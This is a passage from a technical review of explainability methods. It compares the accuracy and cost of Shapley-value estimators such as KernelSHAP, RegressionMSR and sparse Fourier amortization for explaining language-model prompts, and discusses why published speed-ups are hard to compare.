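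The next table gives squared errors relative to the squared size of the true Shapley values, in units of 0.00001. Every method used 40 model calls per variable. Leverage SHAP refines KernelSHAP by sampling the most informative masks more often.

| Data | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR, linear | RegressionMSR, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight datasets | 87.6 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 13.5 |
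| Crime statistics (101 variables) | 9.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Real estate | 0.0023 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

On average, replacing the linear proxy with trees reduces the squared error by a factor of four. On the crime data, which is the closest in size to a 100-word prompt, the factor is 2.3. On the real-estate data the trees make no difference, presumably because a linear model already fits almost perfectly.

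The squared error of a sampling method is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls, so these ratios also indicate how many calls are saved. To match the trees on the crime data, KernelSHAP would need about 3.5 times as many calls, or 14,000 instead of 4,000. With the 8-billion-weight model, those calls would take more than three minutes instead of one.

Learning interactions can reduce the computation needed for ordinary attributions, but only with enough masks. Witter and colleagues report that the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP when few masks are used. The reduction could also be smaller for a language model, because the models explained on the larger datasets were themselves random forests.

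### Paying once per model

All the costs so far are for a single input, and each new input requires new calls to the model. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*, avoid this for some models. They first approximate the model as a short sum of parity functions of its inputs, then use an exact formula for the Shapley values of each parity function.

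For a model with on-off inputs, the formula follows from the one for Fourier coefficients. Suppose the model contains the term 0.6 times the parity of inputs a, b and c, and the parity is +1 at the baseline. Masking can affect this term only through the inputs whose values differ from the baseline:

- If only a differs, the term changes from 0.6 to −0.6, and a gets −1.2.
- If a and b differ, each reverses the effect of the other. Both get 0.
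- If all three differ, the total change is −1.2, and each gets −0.4.

The same short list therefore works for every input and every baseline, without more model calls. In the published version, *SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Representation* (2025), Gorji and colleagues report significant speed-ups over existing methods. They also report that users can trade speed for accuracy by keeping more terms. The formula gives exact scores for the approximation, so the remaining error comes from parity functions that are missing from the list or wrong in it.

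Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, apply a similar idea to biological sequences. Their method builds a sparse Fourier description of the model once, after which each new explanation takes almost no computation. They used it to explain models of guide RNA efficacy, DNA repair and protein fitness, and report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. It also finds high-order interactions.

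This approach suits biological sequences because they have a small alphabet and, in many tasks, a fixed length. Position 17 means the same thing in every sequence, so what the method learns about it from some sequences applies to others. Prompts don't line up this way, because the 17th word of one has no particular relation to the 17th word of another, and each position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Finding a single short list of coefficients for all prompts is therefore much harder than finding one for a single masked prompt.

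An alternative is to train a second network to predict the explanations. *FastSHAP*, an early example from 2021, trains it on the regression problem behind KernelSHAP. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) uses quick, noisy estimates, such as those from permutation sampling, as training targets. A network trained on many inputs can learn the correct scores if the noise averages out to zero, but if the estimator is biased, the network learns the wrong function.

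Such a network saves model calls only after it has explained enough inputs to make up for its training. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), sampling m orders of n variables takes mn + 1 calls, so one order of 100 variables takes 101. A training set of 10,000 inputs with one order each would then take about a million calls, or four hours with the 8-billion-weight model. KernelSHAP, at 4,000 calls per input, would use as many calls to explain about 250 inputs. However, these explainers predict one score per variable, and a user who needs an error estimate for a particular prompt still has to run the explained model.

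### Why published speed-ups are hard to compare

Reported gains range from threefold to a hundred-millionfold, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Method | Reported gain | Compared with | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | about 10-fold | SPEX | Model calls for equal R² |
| ProxySPEX | 3- to 5-fold | SPEX | Total time for equal R² |
| RegressionMSR with trees | 6.5-fold | KernelSHAP | Squared error of Shapley values |
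| RegressionMSR with trees | 390-fold | Best earlier general estimator | Squared error of a wider family of single-variable scores |
| Fourier SHAP | about 10^8-fold | KernelSHAP | Computing cost with a precomputed expansion |

The last row comes from *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025), which also found close agreement between the two sets of scores. Its method looks up terms in a prebuilt expansion, while KernelSHAP reruns the model for every explanation. The factor of 10^8 matters when explaining the same model's outputs for many inputs, but for a single explanation, the computation needed to build the expansion matters far more.

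The choice of baseline explains much of the gap between the two RegressionMSR rows. Shapley values already had good regression methods, so there was less room for improvement. The 390-fold gain is an average over 12 ways of weighting masks, most of which had no comparable method. Even the linear version of RegressionMSR, which has no interactions, had about 1/70 the error of the best earlier estimator. Adding trees reduced the error by a further factor of 5.5.

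The same result can also look large or small depending on the error measure. When squared error is 100 times lower, the typical error is only ten times smaller. For film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX has an R² of 0.87 and LIME has 0.66. That difference could be described as a gain of 21 percentage points, a 32% improvement, or a 2.6-fold reduction in unexplained variance. None of these figures measures how accurately SPEX estimates an individual interaction. Thies and colleagues measure that kind of accuracy by comparing scores with exact values.

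The gain over KernelSHAP differs greatly between datasets. The error ratio is 1.2 on the real-estate data and nearly 400 on NHANES, a US health survey. Witter and colleagues calculated the overall 6.5-fold gain by averaging the errors across datasets before taking the ratio, so the datasets with the largest errors, bicycle rentals and breast cancer, largely determine it.

The number of variables matters most when a method is compared with full enumeration. SPEX uses 1.3 times as many model calls as full enumeration for 14 variables, but 4 × 10^25 times fewer for 100. A fair test for a 100-word prompt would compare methods that are feasible at that length, have them estimate the same score, and count the time for setup, fitting and decoding as well as the model calls.
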